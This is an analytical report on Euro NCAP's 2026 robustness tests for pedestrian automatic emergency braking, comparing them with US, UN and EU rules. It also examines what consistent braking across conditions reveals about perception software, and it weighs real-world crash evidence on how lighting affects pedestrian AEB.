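The car gets these robustness points only if it also earns at least 50% of the scenario's standard-range points. If day and night count together here, as they do for the layers, the threshold is 0.5 points out of 1.0. A car with 0.45 points by day and 0.15 by night would then qualify, even though it earned less than a third of the night points. A car with 0.40 by day and 0.05 by night would get no robustness points, however many layers it could handle.

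### How the laboratories check the predictions

For the nearside adult, Euro NCAP draws the three standard and two extended combinations separately for day and night. It excludes any combination that the manufacturer has predicted as red. The laboratory adds one layer to the standard tests, chosen at random from the claimed layers in the "decision and control" group.

Four layers in that group apply to this scenario. Three change the target's speed, starting position and heading, respectively. In the fourth, a human driver takes over from the robots that steer the car and hold its speed about four seconds before the collision. The driver has to avoid focusing on the dummy, for example by looking at a phone. If the manufacturer claims all four layers and each is equally likely to be drawn, a draw has a one in four chance of selecting target speed.

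Results vary between laboratories, so Euro NCAP allows a tolerance of 2 km/h on impact speed. For a car that starts at 60 km/h, yellow normally means an impact at up to 10 km/h. If the manufacturer predicted yellow, an impact at 12 km/h still counts as yellow, but at 13 km/h the laboratory records the true colour, orange. The tolerance can also work against a manufacturer that predicted orange. If the car then hits the dummy at 9 km/h, the result stays orange, although 9 km/h is in the yellow band.

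The width of the colour bands matters more than this tolerance, because it means the scheme can detect a large loss of braking but not a shrinking safety margin. If the manufacturer predicted yellow, an impact at 1 km/h without the layer and one at 12 km/h with it both count as yellow. A car that stops six metres short of the dummy in the baseline and 40 centimetres short in the variant gets green both times.

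If a car's result doesn't match its prediction in a test without a layer, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, both of which must match. A car that matches its prediction in 80% of runs would pass under this rule 93% of the time. In a test with a layer, a single failure means the layer fails in that scenario. The laboratory then repeats the test without the layer and leaves the layer out of the remaining tests.

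The protocol is not entirely clear about what counts as a failure. Under its general procedure, any drop below the predicted colour is a failure, but under its criterion for a faster pedestrian, only a red result is. The two are consistent if the manufacturer makes a separate prediction with the layer present, which Euro NCAP requires when the predictions come from simulation.

If the same layer fails in two scenarios with the same type of road user, Euro NCAP treats it as failed in every scenario with that type. Suppose a manufacturer claims the target-speed layer for all pedestrian scenarios, and it fails for both the nearside adult and the hidden child. The car would lose:

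| Pedestrian scenario | Robustness points | Applicable layers | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult from the nearside | 0.125 | 10 | 0.013 |
| Adult from the farside | 0.125 | 10 | 0.013 |
| Child from behind parked cars | 0.25 | 10 | 0.025 |
| Adult crossing as the car turns | 0.25 | 9 | 0.028 |
| Total | 0.75 | | 0.078 |

The pedestrian scenarios are worth 10 points in total, so the car loses less than 1% of those points. It can lose twice as much by failing one of the three ordinary daytime tests with the nearside adult, because it then keeps only 67% of the 0.5 points for those tests. If it fails two of the three, it keeps a third of the 0.5 points when the manufacturer used simulation and none when the manufacturer made a self-claim.

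Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car can still get a moderate to good overall rating even if its robustness is limited. They expect later versions of the scheme to give robustness more weight. Until then, a buyer can't tell from a good star rating whether the car copes with faster pedestrians.

### Speed on the track, clothing on paper

The evidence behind a claim depends on the layer. For the nearside adult, the ten layers fall into three groups:

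| Evidence | Layers |
|---|---|
| Prediction, with one layer drawn for track tests | Driver input, target speed, starting position, heading |
| Manufacturer's field data, plus a track test if Euro NCAP asks for one | Headlamp glare, roadside clutter |
| Manufacturer's field data only | Target type, target appearance, bad weather, sun glare |

Laboratories can therefore use track tests to check the effect of target speed, while the data on the effect of clothing come from the manufacturer. A manufacturer that claimed only the last six layers in the table would earn the same 0.075 points as in the earlier example, and no laboratory would test those layers unless Euro NCAP asked.

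For crossing pedestrians, some of the evidence on the effect of lighting comes from braking measured by day and at night. For cyclists in the dark, the evidence comes from field data unless Euro NCAP asks for a test.

Euro NCAP's bulletin on track set-ups for layers describes nine arrangements of roadside clutter for the nearside adult alone, including two parked bicycles, four bollards, and separate poles 7, 12 and 23 centimetres thick. It has no set-up with different clothing. Practical difficulty can hardly be the whole explanation, since a laboratory can change a dummy's coat more easily than it can install a street light, and IIHS and AAA have both run track tests with different outfits.

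### What the manufacturer has to submit

Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), also known as Technical Bulletin CA 003, sets out the evidence for the perception layers. It asks manufacturers for:

- the sensors and the software version;
- the sources of the data, such as test drives or customers' cars;
- the distance driven, with percentages for road type, day and night, clear and cloudy skies, and dry, wet and snowy roads;
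- the detection rate, the accuracy of classification and the rate of false activation;
- at least three video clips of three to five seconds for each claimed layer and type of road user, showing how the system classified them.

The manufacturer also declares that its collision-avoidance strategy in these conditions is the same as in the track tests. Some loss of performance is acceptable if the manufacturer can justify it technically and the function never becomes completely unavailable.

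Manufacturers may leave fields in the form empty when the information is unavailable, irrelevant or commercially sensitive, and they may offer other kinds of evidence instead. The previous edition, Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2025), did not include this permission. The current edition adds that Euro NCAP wants to judge whether each manufacturer has made a reasonable effort to validate its system, not to compare manufacturers' figures or hold them to set targets.

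The form has no field for clothing, body size or illuminance in lux, so a manufacturer could report a 99% detection rate without stating how many of the pedestrians wore reflective workwear. If only a few did, the system might miss most of them without noticeably lowering the overall rate.

The video clips do not fill this gap, because the manufacturer chooses them. A system that recognised only 10% of people in workwear would produce about 100 successful clips from 1,000 encounters. Even a manufacturer acting in good faith could submit three clips of people in warning vests and never discover a problem with full workwear like the one ADAC found. The clips also show only how the system classified a person, not whether the car would have braked in time.

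Field data comes from customers' cars, which encounter people of many builds in clothing a laboratory would not think to test, and the radar reflections come from real bodies rather than dummies. If manufacturers had to report misses separately for each kind of clothing and level of light, along with the number of encounters, the data could be better evidence about unusual outfits than a few runs with a dummy. An independent body would still need to check how the manufacturer identified the misses, because a car cannot log a pedestrian it never detected. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the programme is not fully independent because it relies on manufacturers, and they describe the arrangement as transitional.

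### Euro NCAP's trials with four cars

Euro NCAP's development trials varied the clothing, using a high-visibility jacket and a dark dress. The laboratories also tried a dummy whose legs did not move, one jogging on the spot and a pair of pedestrians. Other runs added speed bumps or made the car weave by about 20 or 40 centimetres.

For each car and variation, Palao and colleagues report whether performance got worse in none, fewer than half, more than half, or all of the runs. They do not give the number of runs, the impact speeds or the braking times, so a car that braked slightly late every time could look the same as one that never braked. Their discussion concentrates on clutter and partly hidden pedestrians, and does not treat the two clothing changes separately. The published results are too coarse to show how much clothing matters.

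Palao and colleagues also report that variations in the decision and control layers tended to do more harm than those in the perception layers, especially changes to the target's speed, heading or starting position. The published evidence for this is limited. The only variations of this type in their overview of the pedestrian runs are the two weaving tests. For the effects of speed, heading and starting position, they cite a paper by Petersson and Ryrberg's team that omits its test results.

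They consider it too early to draw strong conclusions about whether perception or control matters more. The answer also depends on the size of each change. Raising the pedestrian's speed by 60% may do more harm than a dark dress by day but less than reflective strips at night. A ranking of the two groups would partly reflect which clothing and speeds the testers chose.

Palao and colleagues add that consumers gain little from knowing which part of the software failed. Modern systems combine perception and control closely, and future ones may use a single AI model for both. This is reasonable for a star rating, since the pedestrian is equally at risk whichever part fails. But an engineer fixing the fault, or a regulator deciding which other conditions to test, still needs to know the cause.

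### The US rule on pedestrian braking

A rating can award partial credit, but a car that fails a compulsory standard cannot go on sale. FMVSS 127, a compulsory standard from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, applies to new passenger cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, AEB must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). Euro NCAP's crossing tests go up to 60 km/h.

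The standard varies the car's speed and the lighting, and its tests in the dark use both low and high beams. Its scenarios include adults crossing from either side, a child running out from behind parked cars, and an adult standing in the road or walking along it. The pedestrian's direction, pace and size differ between these scenarios, but testers do not change them one at a time. The dummies wear standard clothing, so a car could meet the standard and still fail to brake for someone in reflective workwear.

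NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) set a compliance deadline of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and 1 September 2030 for small ones. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years. The 2029 and 2030 deadlines stand unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports it as a settled change.

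NHTSA cites preliminary tests of 2025 models for its own rating programme. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the cars had trouble at high speeds and in low light, and safety advocates consider the proposed two-year delay unnecessary. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify their cars, which would keep those cars off the market.

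Manufacturers oppose the rule itself as well as its date. Their trade association sued in January 2025 to overturn it, and the case has been on hold since February of that year. The association says the current standard would make cars brake unpredictably, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. It particularly objects to the requirement that a car avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). NHTSA had earlier estimated that the whole rule, including its requirements for braking behind other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year and cost $354 million a year.

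Poor results in the dark suggest that many cars are not ready for the standard, but also that manufacturers have not solved the problem without one, so both sides can cite them. IIHS found that pedestrian AEB makes a negligible difference on dark roads. Weakening the night requirements would therefore remove the part of the rule that addresses AEB's main shortcoming. Extending the deadline and keeping the night tests intact would be less harmful.

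The US also has a five-star rating programme separate from its compulsory standard. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that NHTSA postponed several additions to the programme, including pedestrian AEB, from the 2026 model year to 2027. For now, US buyers have less official information than European buyers about how a car performs with pedestrians.

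### UN and EU rules for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive a car within its lane on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed. It still includes a pedestrian test, in which the car must avoid an adult who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h. The testing body must use different combinations of conditions, and the regulation gives the car's speed, the type and position of the target, and the curve of the lane as examples. It does not list clothing, so a car could pass with the same dummy wearing the same clothes in every test.

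The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless taxis and shuttles. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety work with simulation, track tests and tests on public roads. The scenarios have to suit the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, so a shuttle that runs only by day on a private site needs different tests from a taxi that works in a city at night. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, built around a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

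This approach suits ADS better than a fixed list of tests, because an ADS may be limited to certain roads, speeds or weather. But it does not prescribe a set of outfits or body forms. If a manufacturer argues that its vehicle recognises pedestrians reliably at night, the approval authority must itself think to ask about reflective clothing, dark coats and children. Another authority may ask different questions about the same vehicle. Requiring track tests with a few specified outfits would give every authority at least some comparable evidence.

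### The cost of more variation

Testing every combination on a track would take a great deal of time. Euro NCAP's crossing scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists contain 246 combinations of target, light, car speed and impact location, of which laboratories normally run 45. Running all 246 once without a layer and once with each of the four decision and control layers would take 1,230 runs, or about 100 hours per car at five minutes per run. For 120 cars, that is more than 12,000 hours a year, excluding repeats and variations in clothing.

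Palao and colleagues cite this burden as one reason for introducing robustness in stages, along with the need for different laboratories to get the same results. Manufacturers also want to know the requirements well in advance. A sudden large increase in tests could produce inconsistent scores, which would be unfair to manufacturers and confusing for buyers.

From 2029, Euro NCAP aims to assess ranges of conditions rather than separate test points. A manufacturer might declare the speeds, impact locations and headings for which its system works, and Euro NCAP would evaluate many combinations within those limits. It could then vary the light or weather. This would require more simulation and real-world testing. Palao and colleagues see an opportunity to learn from the methods of automated driving system developers, and they also want to reduce reliance on manufacturers' data.

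More simulation would make it much cheaper to vary speed, starting position and heading. It would not show how clothing affects detection as long as Euro NCAP lets manufacturers simulate perfect perception. The 2029 scheme could then test movement far more thoroughly, with evidence on clothing still as weak as it is now.

A small clothing test would take far less time than a full set of combinations. Five night runs with the dummy in its standard clothes and five in another outfit, all at one car speed, would take 50 minutes per car, or 100 hours a year for 120 cars. Five runs are too few to measure a slight delay, but enough to reveal a car that never reacts to a dummy wearing reflective strips. Euro NCAP could draw the outfit at random from a published set, which would make it harder for manufacturers to tune their systems to one outfit.

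## What consistent performance shows about a perception system

Testers dress the same dummy in a black, a red, a pale grey and a patterned coat in turn, and change nothing else. They repeat each run often enough to rule out chance and record the distance at which the software first detects the dummy. If that distance stays the same within their tolerance, detection did not depend on which of these coats the dummy wore.

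That is an ordinary controlled experiment, and you don't need to know how the software works to draw the conclusion. But the conclusion covers only those four coats, in that light, at that speed, with that version of the software. It doesn't extend to a fifth coat with reflective strips, because such strips caused several AEB systems to miss a dummy they had otherwise detected.

### Evidence against a learned shortcut

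A neural network learns to detect pedestrians by whatever features distinguish them in its training pictures, and these may not be features of the human body. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for a rule that works on the usual test data but fails in harder conditions. Its examples include software that recognised cows in pastures but not on a beach, and software meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture.

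Ordinary tests rarely expose a shortcut, because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures. For example, 95% of the pedestrians in a set of winter street scenes might wear dark trousers. A detector that responds to two dark upright bars could find all of those and score 95%, the same as a detector that responds to the whole outline of the body and misses 5% of pedestrians for unrelated reasons. If everybody wore pale trousers instead, the bar detector would find almost nobody, while the outline detector would still find about 95%.

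Even copies of one program can have equal scores and still differ in this way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. Two cars with the same baseline result may therefore perform very differently in the variants, and so may one car before and after an update. A manufacturer that retrains its perception software has to repeat the variants, even if the baseline result hasn't changed.

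Consistent performance across different coats only rules out shortcuts that involve the coat. The software could still depend on the dummy's swinging legs, the low platform or the bare track behind it, which were present in every run. When testers report what they varied, they should also list what stayed the same, because the software could be relying on any of it.

### Software that has learned the dummy

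The dummy itself is on that list. Manufacturers practise with the standard dummies for years, and recordings from those sessions may end up in the training data. Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP told Auto Express that some manufacturers had tuned their systems to Euro NCAP's tests. If the software recognises the dummy by its smooth face or the platform under its feet, it will brake whatever coat the dummy is wearing.

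Testers can check this with a target the manufacturer has never seen, such as a dummy with a different build, face and leg mechanism. They can also run the platform without a dummy. If the car brakes at the same TTC for the empty platform, the runs with different coats were not evidence that it recognises people.

A poor result with an unfamiliar dummy is harder to interpret. Manufacturers train perception software on real road users, and an altered dummy may no longer resemble them closely enough. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, left changes of appearance out of its track tests for this reason. If the software detects real people of similar build and clothing but not the new dummy, the dummy probably caused the poor result.

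Machine-learning engineers call excessive dependence on familiar examples "overfitting". In *Carrying Out the Second Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, a report from the French research project PRISSMA, Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues note that by early 2024 UN regulators had only discussed tests for overfitting as an initial idea. Euro NCAP's working groups were not developing such tests then either. Euro NCAP's 2026 track tests vary the dummy's movement and surroundings but still use standard dummies.

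### One sensor compensating for another

A car may brake equally well by day and at night because its radar makes up for a camera that detects little in the dark. The consistent braking is real, but it does not show that the camera works well in the dark.

Perez and colleagues tested the effect of Euro NCAP's robustness layers on individual sensors. They mounted two automotive-grade sensors, a forward camera and a long-range radar, on a saloon and drove it through Euro NCAP's car-to-car scenarios. Satellite positioning gave the target's true position to within two centimetres. For each range of distances, they calculated the share of each sensor's readings that included the target, and the errors in the target's measured position and speed.

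In darkness, the camera detected the target far less often and estimated its distance and speed less accurately. Darkness hardly affected the radar. When the target car stood at an angle, the camera detected it less often beyond 100 metres, and the radar's estimate of its sideways position changed noticeably. The other layers had little effect on either sensor. The study used one camera and one radar, and none of the targets was a pedestrian or cyclist, so the results show more about how a loss in one sensor can go unnoticed than about how often this happens.

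The hidden loss matters because it leaves the car more dependent on its other sensors. Suppose a camera misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 40% at night, while the radar misses 5% at any time. If the failures are independent and either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night, a twentyfold increase. Yet a tester who makes 20 night runs has a two in three chance of seeing no failure. Both sensors may also fail at once, for example when a child stands next to a parked car whose radar echo masks the child's.

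A car's list of sensors is a poor guide to whether one sensor can compensate for another. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes night tests of eight small SUVs with pedestrian AEB. The two best performers combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than two cars that had only cameras.

Logging each sensor's detections is the best check. Testers without access to the logs can impair one sensor and see what changes, as Piperno and colleagues did when they put mud on the lidar glass of a research prototype with automated speed control. Covering a sensor completely is less useful because the car may detect the blockage and switch AEB off, in which case testers learn nothing about how the remaining sensors perform.

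### Baselines that are too easy or too hard

Differences in detection can disappear when the car has plenty of time. Suppose the software detects a dummy in a pale jacket from 60 metres and one in a dark coat from 35 metres. With braking at 9 m/s², the time left before full braking must begin is:

| Car speed | Braking distance | Pale jacket | Dark coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3.9 m | 6.7 s | 3.7 s |
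| 50 km/h | 10.7 m | 3.5 s | 1.7 s |
| 80 km/h | 27.4 m | 1.5 s | 0.3 s |

At 30 km/h, the car has plenty of time in both cases, so the testers see no effect. At 80 km/h, the car has a third of a second to go from detecting the dark coat to braking fully, and it will probably hit the dummy. Testers can make the baseline harder until the car only just passes, then run the variants again. Tests near the limits of a vehicle's intended operating conditions are the most informative, so Piperno and colleagues used their second campaign to develop a quick way of finding those limits.

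A baseline scenario can also be so hard that added difficulties barely lower performance. In Perez and colleagues' tests with a crossing car, neither sensor usually detected the target early enough for the researchers to judge the effect of a layer. The camera had a narrow field of view, and the test car had no radars at its corners. A table of those results would show no loss of performance because the sensors already performed so poorly in the baseline.

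A car on sale can be consistent in much the same way. The Volkswagen Taos in the IIHS tests relied on radar alone and, as expected, got essentially the same results in daylight and darkness, but it was the worst of the eight cars in daylight. Its consistency did help at night with low beams, when the Honda CR-V and the Volvo XC40 were the two worst performers. Either a consistency score or a daylight result alone could therefore mislead a buyer, so testers should report the level of performance in each condition as well as how much it varies between conditions.

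### Cars that brake for almost anything

If software brakes for every object that approaches the car's path, it will brake for pedestrians in all twenty outfits on a tester's list. Harmless scenes are the way to find out whether it distinguishes them from anything else. The testers might use a plastic bag blowing across the road, a pedestrian's long shadow, a picture of a person on a parked van, or somebody walking along the pavement. The results for two invented cars might be:

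| Invented results | Car X | Car Y |
|---|---|---|
| Braked for the dummy, 20 outfits | 20 (100%) | 19 (95%) |
| Braked in 20 harmless scenes | 18 (90%) | 1 (5%) |
| Difference | 10 points | 90 points |

Car X responds the same way to every outfit but shows little sign of recognising pedestrians. Car Y missed the pedestrian in one outfit but is much better at telling scenes with a pedestrian from harmless ones. The choice of harmless scenes matters, because braking for an unknown solid object in the road, such as a runaway bin, is often right.

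A manufacturer can also make a car more consistent without improving its perception. Suppose the software detects a pedestrian with 90% confidence in standard clothes and 55% in a dark coat, and the car brakes only above 70%. If the manufacturer lowers the threshold to 50%, the car brakes in both cases, although the software detects the pedestrian in the dark coat no better than before. The car also brakes for a road sign that the software classifies as a pedestrian with 52% confidence. Tests that include only real dangers would miss this false activation, so Petersson and colleagues are right to list the balance between true and false activations among the considerations for new pedestrian tests.

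Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new robustness requirements by adjusting the control logic, a one-time cost, instead of fitting better sensors to every car. This is plausible for the layers that alter the target's movement, which had little effect on the sensors. It is less convincing for darkness, because adjusting the control logic cannot restore detections that the camera never made. The radar would have to supply them. Perez and colleagues also left out weather and appearance, although their review of earlier research suggests that both significantly affect perception.

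### Why the brakes cannot locate the fault

Braking is the last of several steps, so very different faults can produce the same delay. The next table gives invented logs from two cars that travel at 50 km/h and behave identically when the dummy wears standard clothes. All the values are TTCs:

| Invented logs | Standard clothes, both cars | Dark coat, car P | Dark coat, car Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stable detection | 2.8 s | 1.9 s | 2.8 s |
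| Classified as a pedestrian | 2.4 s | 1.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Collision predicted | 1.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.5 s |
| Full braking begins | 1.2 s | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |

Both cars brake 0.3 seconds later for the dark coat and both still stop, so an outside tester who measures only braking can't tell them apart. Car P detects the dummy 0.9 seconds late and makes up most of the delay before it brakes. Car Q detects, classifies and predicts on time but then delays braking, perhaps because its confidence is lower. If the dummy came out from behind a van, car P would have no spare time to make up its delay, while car Q's delay would not grow.

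Errors can also cancel out. If a camera underestimates the distance to a pedestrian by two metres, a car at 50 km/h starts braking 0.14 seconds too early, which could hide a detection delay of the same length. Testers who compare the logs with the target's true position, as Perez and colleagues did, would notice both errors.

Testers can't locate the fault from Euro NCAP's division of its layers into "perception" and "decision and control" either. Perez and colleagues expected changes in the target's movement not to affect the sensors, but some of these changes slightly reduced the accuracy of both the camera and the radar. They concluded that testers cannot completely separate the two groups of layers.

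Some cars already save camera images from just before a crash. Petersson and colleagues used such images from the driver-assistance cameras of Volvo cars to study the surroundings in 33 collisions with crossing pedestrians. They had no other sensor data from those crashes. A manufacturer that also had the perception software could find out whether it had detected each pedestrian, then alter the clothing or light in the images and run the software again. Logs are less helpful when one neural network turns images directly into a planned path, because there may be no separate record of detection to inspect.

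Euro NCAP's answer is that road users need a reliable outcome, whatever the cause. That is a good answer for the conditions laboratories have tested. But a rating also has to represent thousands of untested conditions, where the cause matters because it determines where the next failure is likely to be. Palao and colleagues claim less, describing robustness as an indicator of consistency within a defined range and not a guarantee of behaviour in all conditions.

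### Pedestrian AEB in real crashes

If consistency on the track makes cars safer, the benefit should eventually appear in crash records. The most useful research so far has been on lighting conditions. All of the evidence concerns automatic emergency braking (AEB) rather than automated driving systems (ADS).

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars with and without pedestrian AEB among models that offered it as an option. One of her methods compared crash rates per insured vehicle. The other compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot influence, which stands in for how much the cars are driven. In its simplest form, the reduction is

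1 − (*P*₁ / *K*₁) / (*P*₀ / *K*₀),

where *P* is the number of pedestrian crashes and *K* the number of comparison crashes, for cars with AEB (1) and without it (0). If cars with AEB had 68 pedestrian crashes for every 10,000 comparison crashes and cars without it had 100, the reduction would be 32%.

The largest recent analyses come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US regulator NHTSA. It compares cars in the same way, with cars struck from behind as the comparison group. PARTS published its first statistically significant estimate for pedestrian AEB, a 9% reduction, in *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). Two later PARTS studies, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) and *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), drew on the same data and include cyclists and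 scooter riders as well as pedestrians.

| Study | Crashes | Overall effect | Effect of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, 2022 | Nearly 1,500, about 650 with details of the light | 25–27% fewer | 32% lower odds in daylight, 33% under artificial light, no difference in unlit darkness |
| PARTS, November 2025 | 17,220 with injuries | 8.5% fewer (95% interval 3.6–13.2%) | No significant variation with any condition |
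| PARTS, August 2026 | 7,447 with injuries | Not estimated | Not significant |

Cicchino's results agree well with the track tests. Street lighting appears to matter more than the time of day, and she found no benefit in the dark where headlamps were the only light. That finding comes from a fraction of the 650 crashes, though, so it is better evidence of a much smaller benefit than of none. Darkness may not be the only cause, because she also found no benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, and many unlit roads have high speed limits.

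The PARTS results are weaker evidence of a contradiction than their size suggests. The 2026 study looked only at cars that had already hit somebody and compared the share with AEB across conditions. It didn't measure how many crashes AEB prevented. If AEB worked in good light but not in the dark, cars with AEB should make up a larger share of the crashes on unlit roads than of those in good light.

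How much larger depends on how well AEB works in good light. This example assumes that 30% of cars on the road have pedestrian AEB and that 1,000 of the 7,447 crashes happened on unlit roads, where AEB prevents nothing. If AEB prevents 32% of crashes elsewhere, cars with it make up 23% of the crashes elsewhere and 30% of those on unlit roads. Chance would shift that difference by only about 1.5 percentage points, so PARTS would almost certainly have noticed it. If AEB prevents just 10% of crashes elsewhere, the shares are 28% and 30%, and PARTS would probably miss the difference. A 10% effect in good light is close to what PARTS found overall. Its data therefore cast doubt on a gap as wide as Cicchino's, but pedestrian AEB could still do nothing on unlit roads.

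Good headlamps could also make AEB look more effective at night than it is. Newer cars are more likely to have both, and better headlamps prevent some night crashes by helping the driver. Cicchino adjusted for headlamp quality, but the 2026 PARTS analysis did not adjust for it or for improvements in AEB between model years.

Only the driver's age and the age of the person hit stood out as factors for pedestrian AEB in the 2026 study. Cars with AEB were over-represented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19. PARTS doesn't explain this. Teenagers may run into the road or ride scooters more often, which testers could examine with faster targets and different types of road user.

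### Does a consistent car crash less?

None of these studies links a car's consistency across variants to its crash rate. Cicchino and PARTS compared cars with AEB to cars without it, so a car that brakes equally well whatever coat the pedestrian wears counts the same as one that reacts only to the standard dummy. The agreement between track and road in Cicchino's results is about AEB in general and doesn't show whether more consistent models are safer.

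PARTS came closest in its first 2025 study, which examined whether the effect of AEB varied with a car's results in NHTSA's tests. That comparison covered collisions with the vehicle ahead, and the tests measured a car's performance at fixed points. Euro NCAP has scored robustness only since 2026, so few cars with a robustness score have been on the road long enough to produce useful crash records.

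*Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* analyses 5,894 IIHS track runs, by day and at night, with 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. Researchers could use existing runs like these to calculate how much each model's braking changes between light and dark, then compare that change with the model's crash record. They would need to add back the runs in which AEB did not activate, which the analysis excluded. Excluding them suits a study of braking times but would remove the worst failures from a consistency score.

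To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in pedestrian crash rates between consistent and inconsistent car models, researchers would need about 1,400 crashes in each group, before any adjustment for drivers or roads. Cicchino's 650 crashes with detailed data would be far too few. The 4,173 crashes in PARTS involving cars with pedestrian AEB would be enough for an overall comparison, but probably not for unlit roads alone, where a difference in night performance should matter most.
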